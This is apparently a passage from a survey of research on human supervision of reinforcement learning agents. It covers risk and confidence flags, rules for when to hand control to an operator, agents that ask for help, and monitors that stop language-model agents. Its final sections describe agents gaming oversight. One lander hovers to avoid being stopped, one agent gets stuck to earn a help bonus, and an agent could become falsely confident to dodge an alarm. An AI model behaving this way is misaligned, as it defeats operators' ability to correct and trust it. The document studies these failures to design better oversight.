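| Image marking what most influenced its next action | 22.5% |

The forecast of rewards helped people mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, the only one whose rewards were negative. People identified that agent's goal 50.5% of the time, and the other three agents' goals about 30% of the time on average. Of the four explanations, the forecast is the closest to a risk score because it shows what the agent expects to gain or lose. It helped people notice that something was wrong much more than it helped them work out what a normal agent was doing.

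Other researchers test whether people can predict single actions. *ReShap* (2026) gave 50 people a set of if-then rules for playing Ms. Pac-Man and asked them which move the rules would produce. This mainly tests whether people can read the rules, and an operator watching a neural network has no such rules.

None of these prediction studies gave people a riskiness or stochasticity score. Action stochasticity should matter because it limits how well anyone can predict what an agent will do. At the railway junction, a person who always predicts the short route is right 95% of the time for the ε-greedy robot, but nobody can do better than 55% on average for the Boltzmann robot, however good the explanation. Showing people the Confidence score might at least stop them from relying on a prediction in such an unpredictable state, but this is untested.

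People are also poor judges of how well they predict. Towers and colleagues found that participants were often highly overconfident and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. With the description of the next action, more confident answers were less accurate. In Amir and Amir's second experiment, participants chose the better agent more often with high-gap clips than with random ones, but were no more confident. They saw only a short summary and could not know what it left out.

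*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found a similar mismatch between task scores and survey answers. Explanations that people could act on significantly raised their scores, but a survey at the end showed no significant difference between these explanations, empty ones and none at all. A developer who tests a risk display only by asking operators whether they like it could miss a benefit in the same way.

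### Deciding when to take control

Huang and colleagues were among the first to ask people when they would take control from an agent after seeing its critical states. In their first study, 72 people each saw one of six introductions to an agent that played Pong. Five of the introductions were sets of examples, which the researchers constructed by hand so that each set had at most one fault. One set had no faults, one omitted a critical state, two included a state that was not critical, and one showed the agent choosing the wrong action. The sixth introduction had no examples, only a statement that the agent won 95% of its games.

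Wrong actions had by far the strongest effect. People who had seen one trusted the agent less, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help than people who had seen the correct set (p < 0.0001 for each rating). A missing or extra critical state did not significantly lower the ratings. These two faults slightly raised the number of people who took control in the critical situations, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11).

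A missing critical state means that the agent may not recognise a danger. To notice the omission, people have to remember the states they saw, realise that an important one is absent and guess that the agent would handle it badly. Huang and colleagues admit that their method demands considerable mental effort from the user. Because Pong is simple, people may also have assumed that an agent able to return a ball from one direction could return it from another.

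Almost half of the participants chose to take control in the critical situations, even after seeing the agent act correctly in similar ones. The questionnaire did not penalize taking control, so anyone who felt able to play Pong had little reason to leave the decision to the agent. The groups were also small, averaging 12 people each. If five of 12 people took control in one group, about ten of 12 would have had to do so in another for the difference to be significant under the researchers' test.

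The second study used critical states from trained agents. Sixty people in three groups judged two policies that steered a car along a simulated highway. The better policy crashed about once in 700 time steps and the worse about once in 640. The worse one also failed in a few simple situations that the better one handled. One group saw ten critical states for each policy, another saw random states, and the third watched a one-minute recording. To choose the critical states, the researchers took the most critical 10% of 10,000 time steps, sorted them into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each.

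Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical. Only those who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). They also gave the better policy higher trust ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The two results probably differ for several reasons. A trust rating is an overall verdict, and the worse policy crashed only about 9% more often per time step, so it was reasonable to rate the two policies similarly. The questions about taking control described particular situations, including two in which only the better policy had learned to drive safely. The analysis of takeovers also drew on more data, using 840 answers (60 people, two policies and seven situations), compared with 120 for the question about trust.

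However, those 840 answers are not fully independent. A participant who disliked one policy would probably have given it high takeover ratings in all seven situations. The reported analysis accounts for some people being more inclined to take control in general, but not for each person's opinion of each policy. The p-value of 0.001 therefore probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

Because the test also pooled all seven situations, it shows that people took control more often from the worse policy, but not that they did so in the situations where that policy would fail. Across both policies, people who had seen critical states were less likely to take control than the other groups. Taking control less often would be an improvement if the other groups intervened needlessly, but it could be harmful with a car that crashes every few hundred steps.

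Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing a riskiness score on takeovers, because its critical states were chosen using the best-minus-average gap. But people saw those states beforehand, as an introduction to the policy, and then answered questions about fixed situations. The study did not test whether they would notice a danger in moving traffic, or whether a flag at that moment would help.

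### Trials in which people could take control

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) reports an experiment in which 155 people supervised a simulated robot that had to cross a grid with hidden craters, any of which would end the task. Participants could switch between manual and automatic driving at any time, or abort. The robot's policy was computed by planning rather than learned by trial and error, but it used the same rewards and action values as a reinforcement learning agent.

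Before some of the tasks, the robot reported its confidence in reaching the goal on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". To calculate it, the program simulated the task 100 times and compared the total positive returns with the total negative returns. The report used the spread of outcomes, as IxDRL's Stochasticity does, but it distinguished gains from losses and described the whole task instead of a single moment.

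As published, the formula never gives a score below the middle of the scale, so a robot certain to end in a crater would report "fair" confidence. The researchers presumably used a different version in the experiment, but the published one needs correcting before anyone reuses it.

People had significantly fewer failures when they got these reports than when they got none. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and give an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.22, but their test statistic of 19.8 for 904 tasks corresponds to 0.15, which most researchers would call small. The number of aborted tasks also rose, so people avoided some of the failures by giving up on the task. Giving up can be sensible when a robot is expensive, but it is a different skill from taking control just before the robot reaches a crater.

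The reports did not significantly raise people's trust in the robot. How well it drove had a far larger effect. Some participants saw a robot that moved at random half of the time, and its reliability ratings were one standard deviation lower than the competent robot's. This is reassuring, because a report that raised trust regardless of how well the robot drove would encourage over-reliance.

Conlon and colleagues measure trust with ratings and also with the number of moves the robot makes minus the number the person makes, divided by the total. If the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10, the result is 0.5. This measures how much the person relies on the robot, but not whether that reliance is justified.

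The payment rules make that hard to judge. Participants lost 0.1 points for each manual move, 3 for aborting and 5 for failing, so they lost 3 points by driving 30 squares by hand. Even a person who never made a mistake would have gained by driving the whole way only if the robot was more than 60% likely to fail. Someone who left the robot on automatic after a bad report might have calculated that driving by hand would lose more points.

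*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes an experiment with a similar result. People who supervised simulated delivery robots completed more deliveries when the robots reported both their expected outcome and the quality of their planning. They also trusted the robots slightly more. In both experiments, a forecast of possible outcomes helped people decide how to use a robot. Neither experiment tested a score that changes from one action to the next.

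### Live flags, false alarms and over-reliance

A forecast made at the start can become outdated as the robot moves. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) proposes a method that recalculates a robot's confidence whenever its actual state differs surprisingly from the one it predicted. This could warn an operator during a task without sending constant updates. The developers tested it on a delivery task but had not yet tried it with people.

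*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a trial of live alerts at sea. A vision-language model on a vessel looked for hazards, such as a flag marking a diver, and chose an evasive route. People watched from a remote control room and could override the system. In an accompanying study, five participants spoke their thoughts aloud and later answered questions about what they needed between the alert and the override. Such a study can improve a display, but it is too small to show how many accidents the alerts would prevent. The alerts were based on the model's reading of the camera image, not on a riskiness or stochasticity score.

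Designers of live flags have to decide how often to interrupt. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, name three problems with highlighting every possible danger: too many alarms at once, inappropriate reliance on alarms, and alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding after too many false warnings. They trained a reinforcement learning agent to choose what to highlight for a person who oversees four delivery drones. The screen shows eight readings for each drone, 32 in all. At every time step, the highlighting agent receives the reward

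R = −Σ w |actual − believed| − H × (number of highlights)

where the sum runs over all 32 readings, "believed" is what the user thinks the reading is, and w is the importance of the reading. H is the cost of one highlight for one time step.

In Klößner and colleagues' trained example, H was 500 and the weight for a working rotor was 100, so a rotor failure that the user had not noticed incurred a penalty of 100 per time step. A highlight that alerted the user within one step would be worthwhile only if the user would otherwise have missed the failure for more than five steps. This approach can avoid pointless alarms, since highlighting a danger that the user already knows about has no benefit.

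This experiment used a simulated user. A model predicted where a person would look next, and the program counted every reading she looked at as learned. A real operator may look at a warning and fail to take it in. The trained agent often highlighted critical events, but sometimes left out a highlight that would probably have helped. Klößner and colleagues call the results preliminary and plan to test the method with real users.

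Their paper gives no figures for alarm fatigue, but the Beamrider results show how serious it could be for a riskiness score. At one loss per 1,000 decisions, only about one in 106 of the A3C agent's flags would come just before a loss, so an operator who took five seconds to check each flag would spend almost nine minutes for every real warning. If the false alarms led her to check only a random third of the flags, she would see a warning before about 16% of losses instead of 47%.

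Missed alarms cause the opposite problem, because people who trust the flags may stop watching for themselves. Suppose an operator would spot 60% of the dangers without flags. With flags, she responds to all of the 47% that are flagged but spots only 20% of the rest. Her total is then 47% + 0.2 × 53%, or about 58%, slightly worse than before. To do better than she did without flags, she would have to spot at least a quarter of the unflagged dangers.

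For the other Beamrider agent, whose flags preceded only 22% of losses, she would have to keep spotting almost half of them. These calculations favor the flags because they assume that she can always act in time. The figures for her attention are invented, and measuring them would require an experiment in which people supervise a trained agent with and without live flags. The researchers would have to count both the flags people answered and the dangers they caught without one.

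## When a flag should lead to a handover, and trials of agents that ask for help

A flag is worth answering only if the operator would do enough better than the agent to justify the interruption. Suppose the agent makes a mistake at a decision with probability p, the operator would make it with probability q, and the mistake loses g units of reward. Interrupting the operator costs c in the same units. Leaving the agent alone loses pg on average and a handover loses qg + c, so a handover pays when

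(p − q) × g > c

Suppose an operator errs 1% of the time and an interruption carries a penalty of 2. If the stakes are 100 and the agent errs 2% of the time, a handover reduces the expected loss by 0.01 × 100 = 1, so she should leave the agent alone. If the stakes are 20 and the agent errs 20% of the time, a handover reduces it by 0.19 × 20 = 3.8, so she should step in. An alarm based on Riskiness would rank the first decision higher, even though only the second justifies a handover.

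Riskiness supplies only g. Evidence about p has to come from somewhere else, such as the agent's record in similar situations, disagreement within an ensemble, or signs that the task is going badly. The rule also shows how much evidence the operator needs, because p has to exceed q + c/g:

| Stakes g | Agent's error rate above which a handover pays (q = 1%, c = 2) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 41% |
| 20 | 11% |
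| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% |

Higher stakes lower the agent error rate at which a handover becomes worthwhile, but never below the operator's error rate. If the operator is worse at the task than the agent, a handover does more harm as the stakes rise. If larger gaps between action values make errors rarer, as Farahmand and colleagues argued, the agent may least need help with the decisions that have the highest Riskiness.

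Because the rule uses average returns, it ignores how much outcomes vary by chance. At the railway junction the short route has the higher mean, so by this measure the robot makes no mistake by taking it. An operator who judges routes by their CVaR at 10% would say the robot makes a mistake on every trip, with stakes of 17.8. A handover would then nearly always be worthwhile, but she would be better off having the robot retrained than being interrupted every day.

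Both q and c are hard to measure. The relevant q is the error rate of someone just interrupted during another task, which may be much higher than her usual rate. Alarm fatigue probably makes both q and c rise with the number of flags.

### Thresholds and budgets

A designer who cannot quantify the burden of an interruption may still know how many interruptions the operator can handle. The program can then rank decisions by (p − q) × g and hand over only the highest-ranked ones, up to that limit. This has the same effect as raising c until the number of handovers falls within the limit.

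In practice, decisions arrive one at a time, so the program has to set a threshold from past scores. A threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores flags about 5% of decisions, as long as new scores resemble past ones. If the program keeps updating the threshold, it still flags about 5% when the agent has become excellent or the day's work contains no hazards. A fixed threshold avoids this, but can produce more flags than one person can answer when conditions get worse.

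An agent's flags can stay within a budget and still not be worth answering. In the Beamrider example, about one in 106 of the A3C agent's flags came just before a loss. Even for an operator who made no mistakes and always acted in time, answering them would be worthwhile only if a loss were more than 106 times as bad as an interruption.

### Agents that ask an expert for help

ThriftyDAgger (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trains an agent to imitate an expert, and the designer sets a budget for the share of steps on which the expert should act. The agent hands control to the expert when a state seems novel or when it estimates a high risk of failure. It measures novelty by disagreement among several copies of the policy, much as IxDRL's Familiarity uses disagreement among world models. Both signals are evidence about p.

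Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, argue that novelty poorly predicts when people step in. In one of their driving examples, the car in front turned suddenly and a human expert would have intervened, but the copies of the policy agreed. In another, the copies disagreed on a bend that the agent was handling well.

Their alternative, AIM, learns a score from the expert's corrections. In states where the expert has acted, the program trains the score towards −1 for her action and towards +1 for the agent's action if it differs from hers by more than a set amount. It then passes these values back to earlier states, as ordinary reinforcement learning does with future reward, so the score can rise before the agent goes wrong. Without this step, the trained agents completed 57% of their test drives instead of 82%.

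AIM hands control to the expert when the score is above the 95th percentile of scores from the agent's own past driving. The expert keeps control until the agent's proposed action is close to the expert's own. The threshold was meant to flag only 5% of states, but the expert controlled 24% of all steps in the driving test, so a limit on requests can be a poor guide to the expert's workload.

Cai and colleagues compared AIM with other methods in a driving simulator and in a grid world where the agent has to open doors to reach a goal. They limited the expert's involvement to 2,000 steps. Every step counted toward that limit in methods where the expert decides when to act, because she has to watch throughout.

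| Method | Who starts a handover | Driving: expert's share of steps | Driving: success | Grid: expert's share of steps | Grid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 45% | 61% | 12% | 20% |
| PVP | Expert | 19% | 62% | 12% | 34% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | Agent | 55% | 60% | 36% | 38% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Agent | 21% | 58% | 27% | 42% |
| AIM | Agent | 24% | 82% | 9% | 63% |

The experts that AIM's agents imitated succeeded 84% of the time in driving and 78% in the grid, and the agents came close to those rates. In the grid, AIM used about 400 expert steps, compared with 2,000 for ThriftyDAgger. In driving, the expert's share of steps was slightly higher with AIM than with ThriftyDAgger, so AIM's advantage there came from better-chosen requests. The comparison with HG-DAgger and PVP assumes that a step of watching is as tiring for the expert as a step of driving. If watching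 were half as tiring, those two methods should have been given more training.

No people took part in the experiments. The expert was a neural network, which takes over instantly and is unaffected by fatigue or interruptions. This makes c practically zero, and Cai and colleagues also assume that the expert acts correctly. Their experiments therefore show that a learned trigger can choose good moments for teaching, but not whether a person would answer the requests well.

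AIM's score also does not measure stakes. A robot that steers around a puddle that the expert drives through gets the same +1 as one that turns towards the canal, provided that both actions differ enough from the expert's. In terms of the decision rule, the score estimates how likely the agent is to depart from the expert. Multiplying it by an estimate of g would be an obvious next step.

### A trigger for stalled progress

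A robot can also need help when nothing dangerous is happening. It may push a plug against the edge of a socket for a minute without breaking anything. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniIntervene* that such safe but unproductive attempts account for most of the human effort when robots learn with a supervisor present.

Their trigger follows the estimated value V of the robot's situation, on a scale from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at completion. If V normally rises by at least ε per step, a step on which it rises by ΔV has a shortfall of ε − ΔV. The program adds up the recent shortfalls:

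R = (1 − V) × Σ γᵢ (ε − ΔVᵢ)

The weight γᵢ is smaller for older steps, and the factor 1 − V reduces the score when the task is nearly finished. If ε is 0.02 and V has stayed at 0.3 for four steps with weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, R is 0.7 × 0.02 × 3.44 = 0.048. If V had risen by 0.02 on each step, R would be zero. A separate network learns to predict R, and the program intervenes when the prediction is high enough.

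Control passes to a second policy, the recovery policy, rather than to a person. The program searches its memory for a similar failure and finds a good state that the robot reached afterwards. The recovery policy then steers the robot towards that state. A person can still take over if this does not work.

Deng and colleagues tested the system on one robot arm with five tasks: picking out an eggplant, inserting a tube, inserting a memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel.

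| Training method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations only | 54% | – |
| Reinforcement learning, person decides when to step in | 81% | 34.3% |
| The same, with a failure predictor and recovery policy | 77% | 24.6% |
| The same, with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |

The reduction in human effort is convincing because it appeared in all five tasks. The largest drop in percentage points was for folding the towel, where the share of steps under human control fell from 49.8% to 24.1%. The gain in success is less certain. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, 20 per task, and chance would produce a difference of seven or more successes about one time in six.

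The trigger was of limited use without a good plan for what to do next. On two of the tasks, people controlled 11.1% of steps with the full system. This rose to 16.9% when the researchers removed the part that follows the value over time, and to 16.1% when they kept the trigger but removed the remembered target for recovery.

The measure of effort also doesn't count time spent watching. A supervisor who controls the arm for 14.6% of the steps may still have to watch it for all of them. The trial shows that an automatic recovery policy can take over much of a supervisor's manual work, but not whether the supervisor could safely do something else in the meantime.

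### When people take over without being asked

If a flag is meant to bring a person in when she would choose to act, it helps to know what makes people act. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people, all familiar with remote control of robots, as they supervised a simulated arm learning three tasks. They watched two camera views and could take control at any time with a hand-held controller. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 time steps.

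The researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its values as a standard. The ratio of the value of the agent's action to that of the best action in the same state was almost the same at takeovers as at other moments. But every participant tended to take over after the value of the state had stalled or fallen over the preceding steps.

They also tested how well simple rules predicted takeovers in data they had set aside. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the rule predicted.

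| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at people's average rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| The agent's action is much worse than the best one | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| The state's value has stalled or fallen | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Progress was the better predictor, but more than four in five of its predictions were wrong. This may be partly because people react late or differ in patience. The researchers chose one window and one threshold for all participants and tasks, which would obscure such differences.

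As a further check, the researchers trained six learning methods with simulated supervisors that followed one of the three rules, then ranked the methods by final success under each rule. The progress rule produced the same ranking as trials with four real people, while the other two rules matched less well. Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck.

There is reason for caution before applying this to other tasks. According to the description of the procedure, the participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or "making insufficient progress". If they had been instructed to step in then, the main finding partly repeats that instruction.

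The tasks also had few single actions bad enough for a per-action score to detect. The robot earned a reward only for finishing, and it could usually retry a failed grasp. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, an action that wastes three steps still has 97% of the best action's value. None of the three tasks had a canal, where one action would have lost almost everything. People supervising a robot near a canal might well react to a single dangerous choice.

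This is also not a direct test of Riskiness, because Teegavarapu and colleagues measured how much worse the agent's chosen action was than the best one, whereas Riskiness ignores which action the agent takes. Still, the result points to a weakness of any score computed from one state. A robot that has been pushing at a locked door for a minute is in much the same state as one that has just arrived there, so Riskiness, Stochasticity and Confidence would be much the same for both, even though an operator would want to help only the first.

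IxDRL's Goal Conduciveness, the recent slope of the agent's value estimate, can distinguish these two robots and is similar to the measure that best predicted takeovers. But it uses the agent's own value estimates, whereas the study used those of a separately trained reference policy. If an agent's value estimate wrongly rises while it is stuck, Goal Conduciveness would show good progress.

A stall is evidence about p, so it complements Riskiness instead of replacing it. On the way to the canal, the robot makes perfect progress until it drives in, so a trigger based on progress would come too late, while Riskiness could flag the corner in advance. At the locked door, Riskiness may be low throughout, and only the lack of progress shows that the robot needs help.

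### How often the person makes things better

The same recordings give some idea of q. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how many steps the reference policy would need to finish after each human action, and divided this by the number it would need after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for actions during takeovers and 1.91 for demonstrations of the whole task. So people's actions were further from the best one when they took over from the robot than when they controlled it from the start.

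In 30.1% of the takeovers, the robot ended further from its goal than it started, judged by the reference values. The human action was better than the one the robot would have taken in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant.

These figures probably exaggerate people's mistakes. Someone may back the arm away from an object to approach it from the other side, and the reference policy, which has learned one way of grasping it, will score this as lost progress. The participants also had simplified controls that could move the gripper but not rotate it. A correction made up of many low-scoring actions can still rescue the attempt.

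Even so, a q of 0.01 would be optimistic for this kind of work. With stakes of 20, a p of 0.20 and an interruption cost of 2, a handover is worthwhile only if the operator errs less than 10% of the time. A designer should measure this error rate with people who take over in the middle of a task, because they probably make fewer errors when they do the whole task themselves.

### Limiting false interventions for language-model agents

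Agents built on language models can run for hundreds of steps, reading files, editing code and calling other programs. Operators often stop them with simple rules, such as a limit on the number of steps. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning such rules while limiting how often they stop a run that would have succeeded.

The method starts with a large set of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the last tool call failed or whether the agent has repeated an earlier action. From past runs, a search program learns a monitor that combines some of these conditions with "and" and "or". The monitor fires at a step if the combination is true. Since successful runs also contain errors and repetitions, one firing is weak evidence, so the program accumulates evidence over the run:

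E = Π exp(λXₛ) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(λ))

Here Xₛ is 1 if the monitor fires at step s and 0 otherwise, p₀ is a reference rate of firing, and λ sets how strongly each step counts. E starts at 1, and the program stops the run when E reaches 1/α.

In the published test, p₀ was 0.78, λ was about 0.328 and α was 0.01. Each time the monitor fires, E is multiplied by 1.065, and each silent step multiplies it by 0.768, so one silent step cancels about four firings. If the monitor fires at every step, E passes 100 at step 73. If it fires at 90% of steps, E takes about 150 steps to get there, and if it fires at 80%, E tends to fall and the run continues.

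If the monitor fires with probability 0.78, the average multiplier is 0.78 × 1.065 + 0.22 × 0.768 = 1, so E behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. So if the monitor's average firing probability stays at or below p₀ in all but a share ε₀ of successful runs, the chance of stopping a successful run is at most ε₀ + α.

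Chen and colleagues set ε₀ to 0.1, which would give a limit of 11% if p₀ were known to be correct. Because they learn both the rules and p₀ from a limited number of past runs, the full guarantee includes a margin for error. It also holds only with a chosen probability, since an unlucky set of past runs could give misleading results.

The test used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software problems, with a small language model as the agent. The program learned from 180 runs and was tested on the other 120, of which 22 would have succeeded and 98 would have failed. It stopped 29 of the failing runs and 3 of the successful ones, which cut the amount of text the agent processed by 34%.

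The interventions lost three of the 22 successful runs, a false intervention rate of 13.6%. With so few successful runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%. The share of successes among the runs that continued rose from 18.3% to 21.6%. This is an improvement only if saving a third of the computing matters more than losing three solutions.

The guarantee covers only runs that would have succeeded, so it does not limit the share of stops that are mistakes. In this test, 29 of the 32 stops were correct, mainly because most runs were failing anyway. Suppose instead that an agent would succeed in 980 of 1,000 runs and the monitor had the same error rates. The monitor would stop about 134 runs that would have succeeded and 6 that would have failed, so only about one stop in 24 would be justified.

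The guarantee also depends on new runs resembling past ones within each group, the successful and the failing. An update to the agent or a new kind of task can break this assumption. The method also requires that replacing a few of the training runs not change the learned monitor's behaviour too much, and the guarantee weakens if it does.

The calculation does not include the stakes or the operator. A false stop counts the same whether it interrupts a spelling correction or an urgent repair, as does a missed failure whether it wastes an hour or deletes a database. The guarantee limits how often the program intervenes needlessly, which helps control the total disruption. To apply the decision rule, a designer would still need g for each run and q for whoever takes over.

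Lowering α makes false interventions rarer but requires more evidence, so the program stops fewer failing runs and stops them later. With the test's settings, it could not stop any run before step 73. The program therefore suits an agent that is slowly wasting money, but it could not prevent a disastrous command at step 10.

### What the agent learns from being interrupted

Many of these systems keep training the agent on runs in which people stepped in, which can distort the values used to compute the alarm. Suppose the robot turns towards the canal, the operator takes over at the last moment, and the parcel arrives for a return of 8. Ordinary training credits the wrong turning with almost the full 8, because a good result followed it. The gap in value between the two turnings then shrinks from 18 to nearly zero, so the alarm stops going off at the corner where the operator is needed most.

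*TORL-VLA* (2026) addresses this problem in a robot that handles cups, latches and eggs. Alongside the usual action values, its developers train a second set that stops at the point of takeover. If the robot was mostly in control during one short block of actions and a person during the next, the program ignores everything afterwards and subtracts a fixed penalty. With a penalty of 5, the turning towards the canal would be worth −5, and the gap would be 13. The developers use these values to train the robot, but an alarm could use them too. The resulting Riskiness would depend partly on the penalty, which is the designer's guess at what would have happened without help.

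The opposite distortion arises if the program rewards the agent for following human corrections. Teegavarapu and colleagues add a bonus to every step that a person controls, so that the agent explores where people have led it. If ordinary training passed this bonus back to earlier steps, the agent would have a reason to get stuck, because a person would then help and it would receive the bonus. An agent trained this way did get stuck in a simple navigation task. The researchers prevent this by using a separate set of values, without the bonus, for later steps.

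With that protection, the method reduced the need for help. When a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a bag, people controlled 18% of the training steps, compared with 25% for the best competing method, and the robot later succeeded in half of its attempts instead of none. In a task with a test tube of coffee beans, people controlled 11% of the steps instead of 24%, and the success rate was 70% instead of 30%, though each method had only ten test attempts.

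Penalising the agent for every interruption can teach it to avoid interruptions without doing its task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated lunar lander with a supervisor that stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent that learned only to avoid being stopped avoided every intervention by staying in the air, so it never completed its task.

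Whether avoidance works depends on how much the agent can learn from the interruptions. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy is never stopped. If she stops the delivery robot only when it turns towards the canal, a robot that never leaves the depot avoids interruption as well as one that makes its deliveries. Pronovost and colleagues tested this with a simulated supervisor that stopped the agent when its action was worse than the best one by more than a threshold B. Training by avoidance worked well when B was small and became worse as B grew.

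This conflicts with the decision rule. An operator who follows the rule saves her attention by ignoring small mistakes and stepping in only when a great deal is at stake, but the agent learns least about the task from this kind of signal. A designer may therefore want more handovers during training than after it, even though many of them would not be worth the interruption apart from what they teach the agent.

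The researchers' remedy is to keep the agent close to the policy it had before the interruptions began. At each step, the program subtracts

φ(s,a) + ω D(π, π₀)

from the agent's reward. The first term is the probability that the supervisor stops the action, D measures how far the new policy π departs from the old policy π₀ in that state, and ω is a small weight. The lander, which already had some idea of how to land, then learned to land gently. The method was also more robust when the supervisor reacted late, which makes it harder for the agent to work out which action caused the stop.

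The method relies on the old policy containing useful knowledge. Pronovost and colleagues started from a policy that had learned only to avoid interventions and that succeeded about half of the time. Further training hardly changed its success rate. All their supervisors were programs. A human supervisor might notice the lander hovering and stop it, which would give the agent the missing information.

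An alarm based on the agent's own outputs gives it one more way to avoid interruptions. If the agent is penalised when low Confidence brings in the operator, it can avoid the penalty by becoming decisive, even where it is wrong. A developer can guard against this by computing the alarm from a model that the agent's training cannot change. Deng and colleagues did so for a different reason, training the value function behind their trigger on recorded runs and then freezing it. The agent could still learn to seek out states that the frozen function overrates, so the developer would have to keep comparing the alarm with actual failures.
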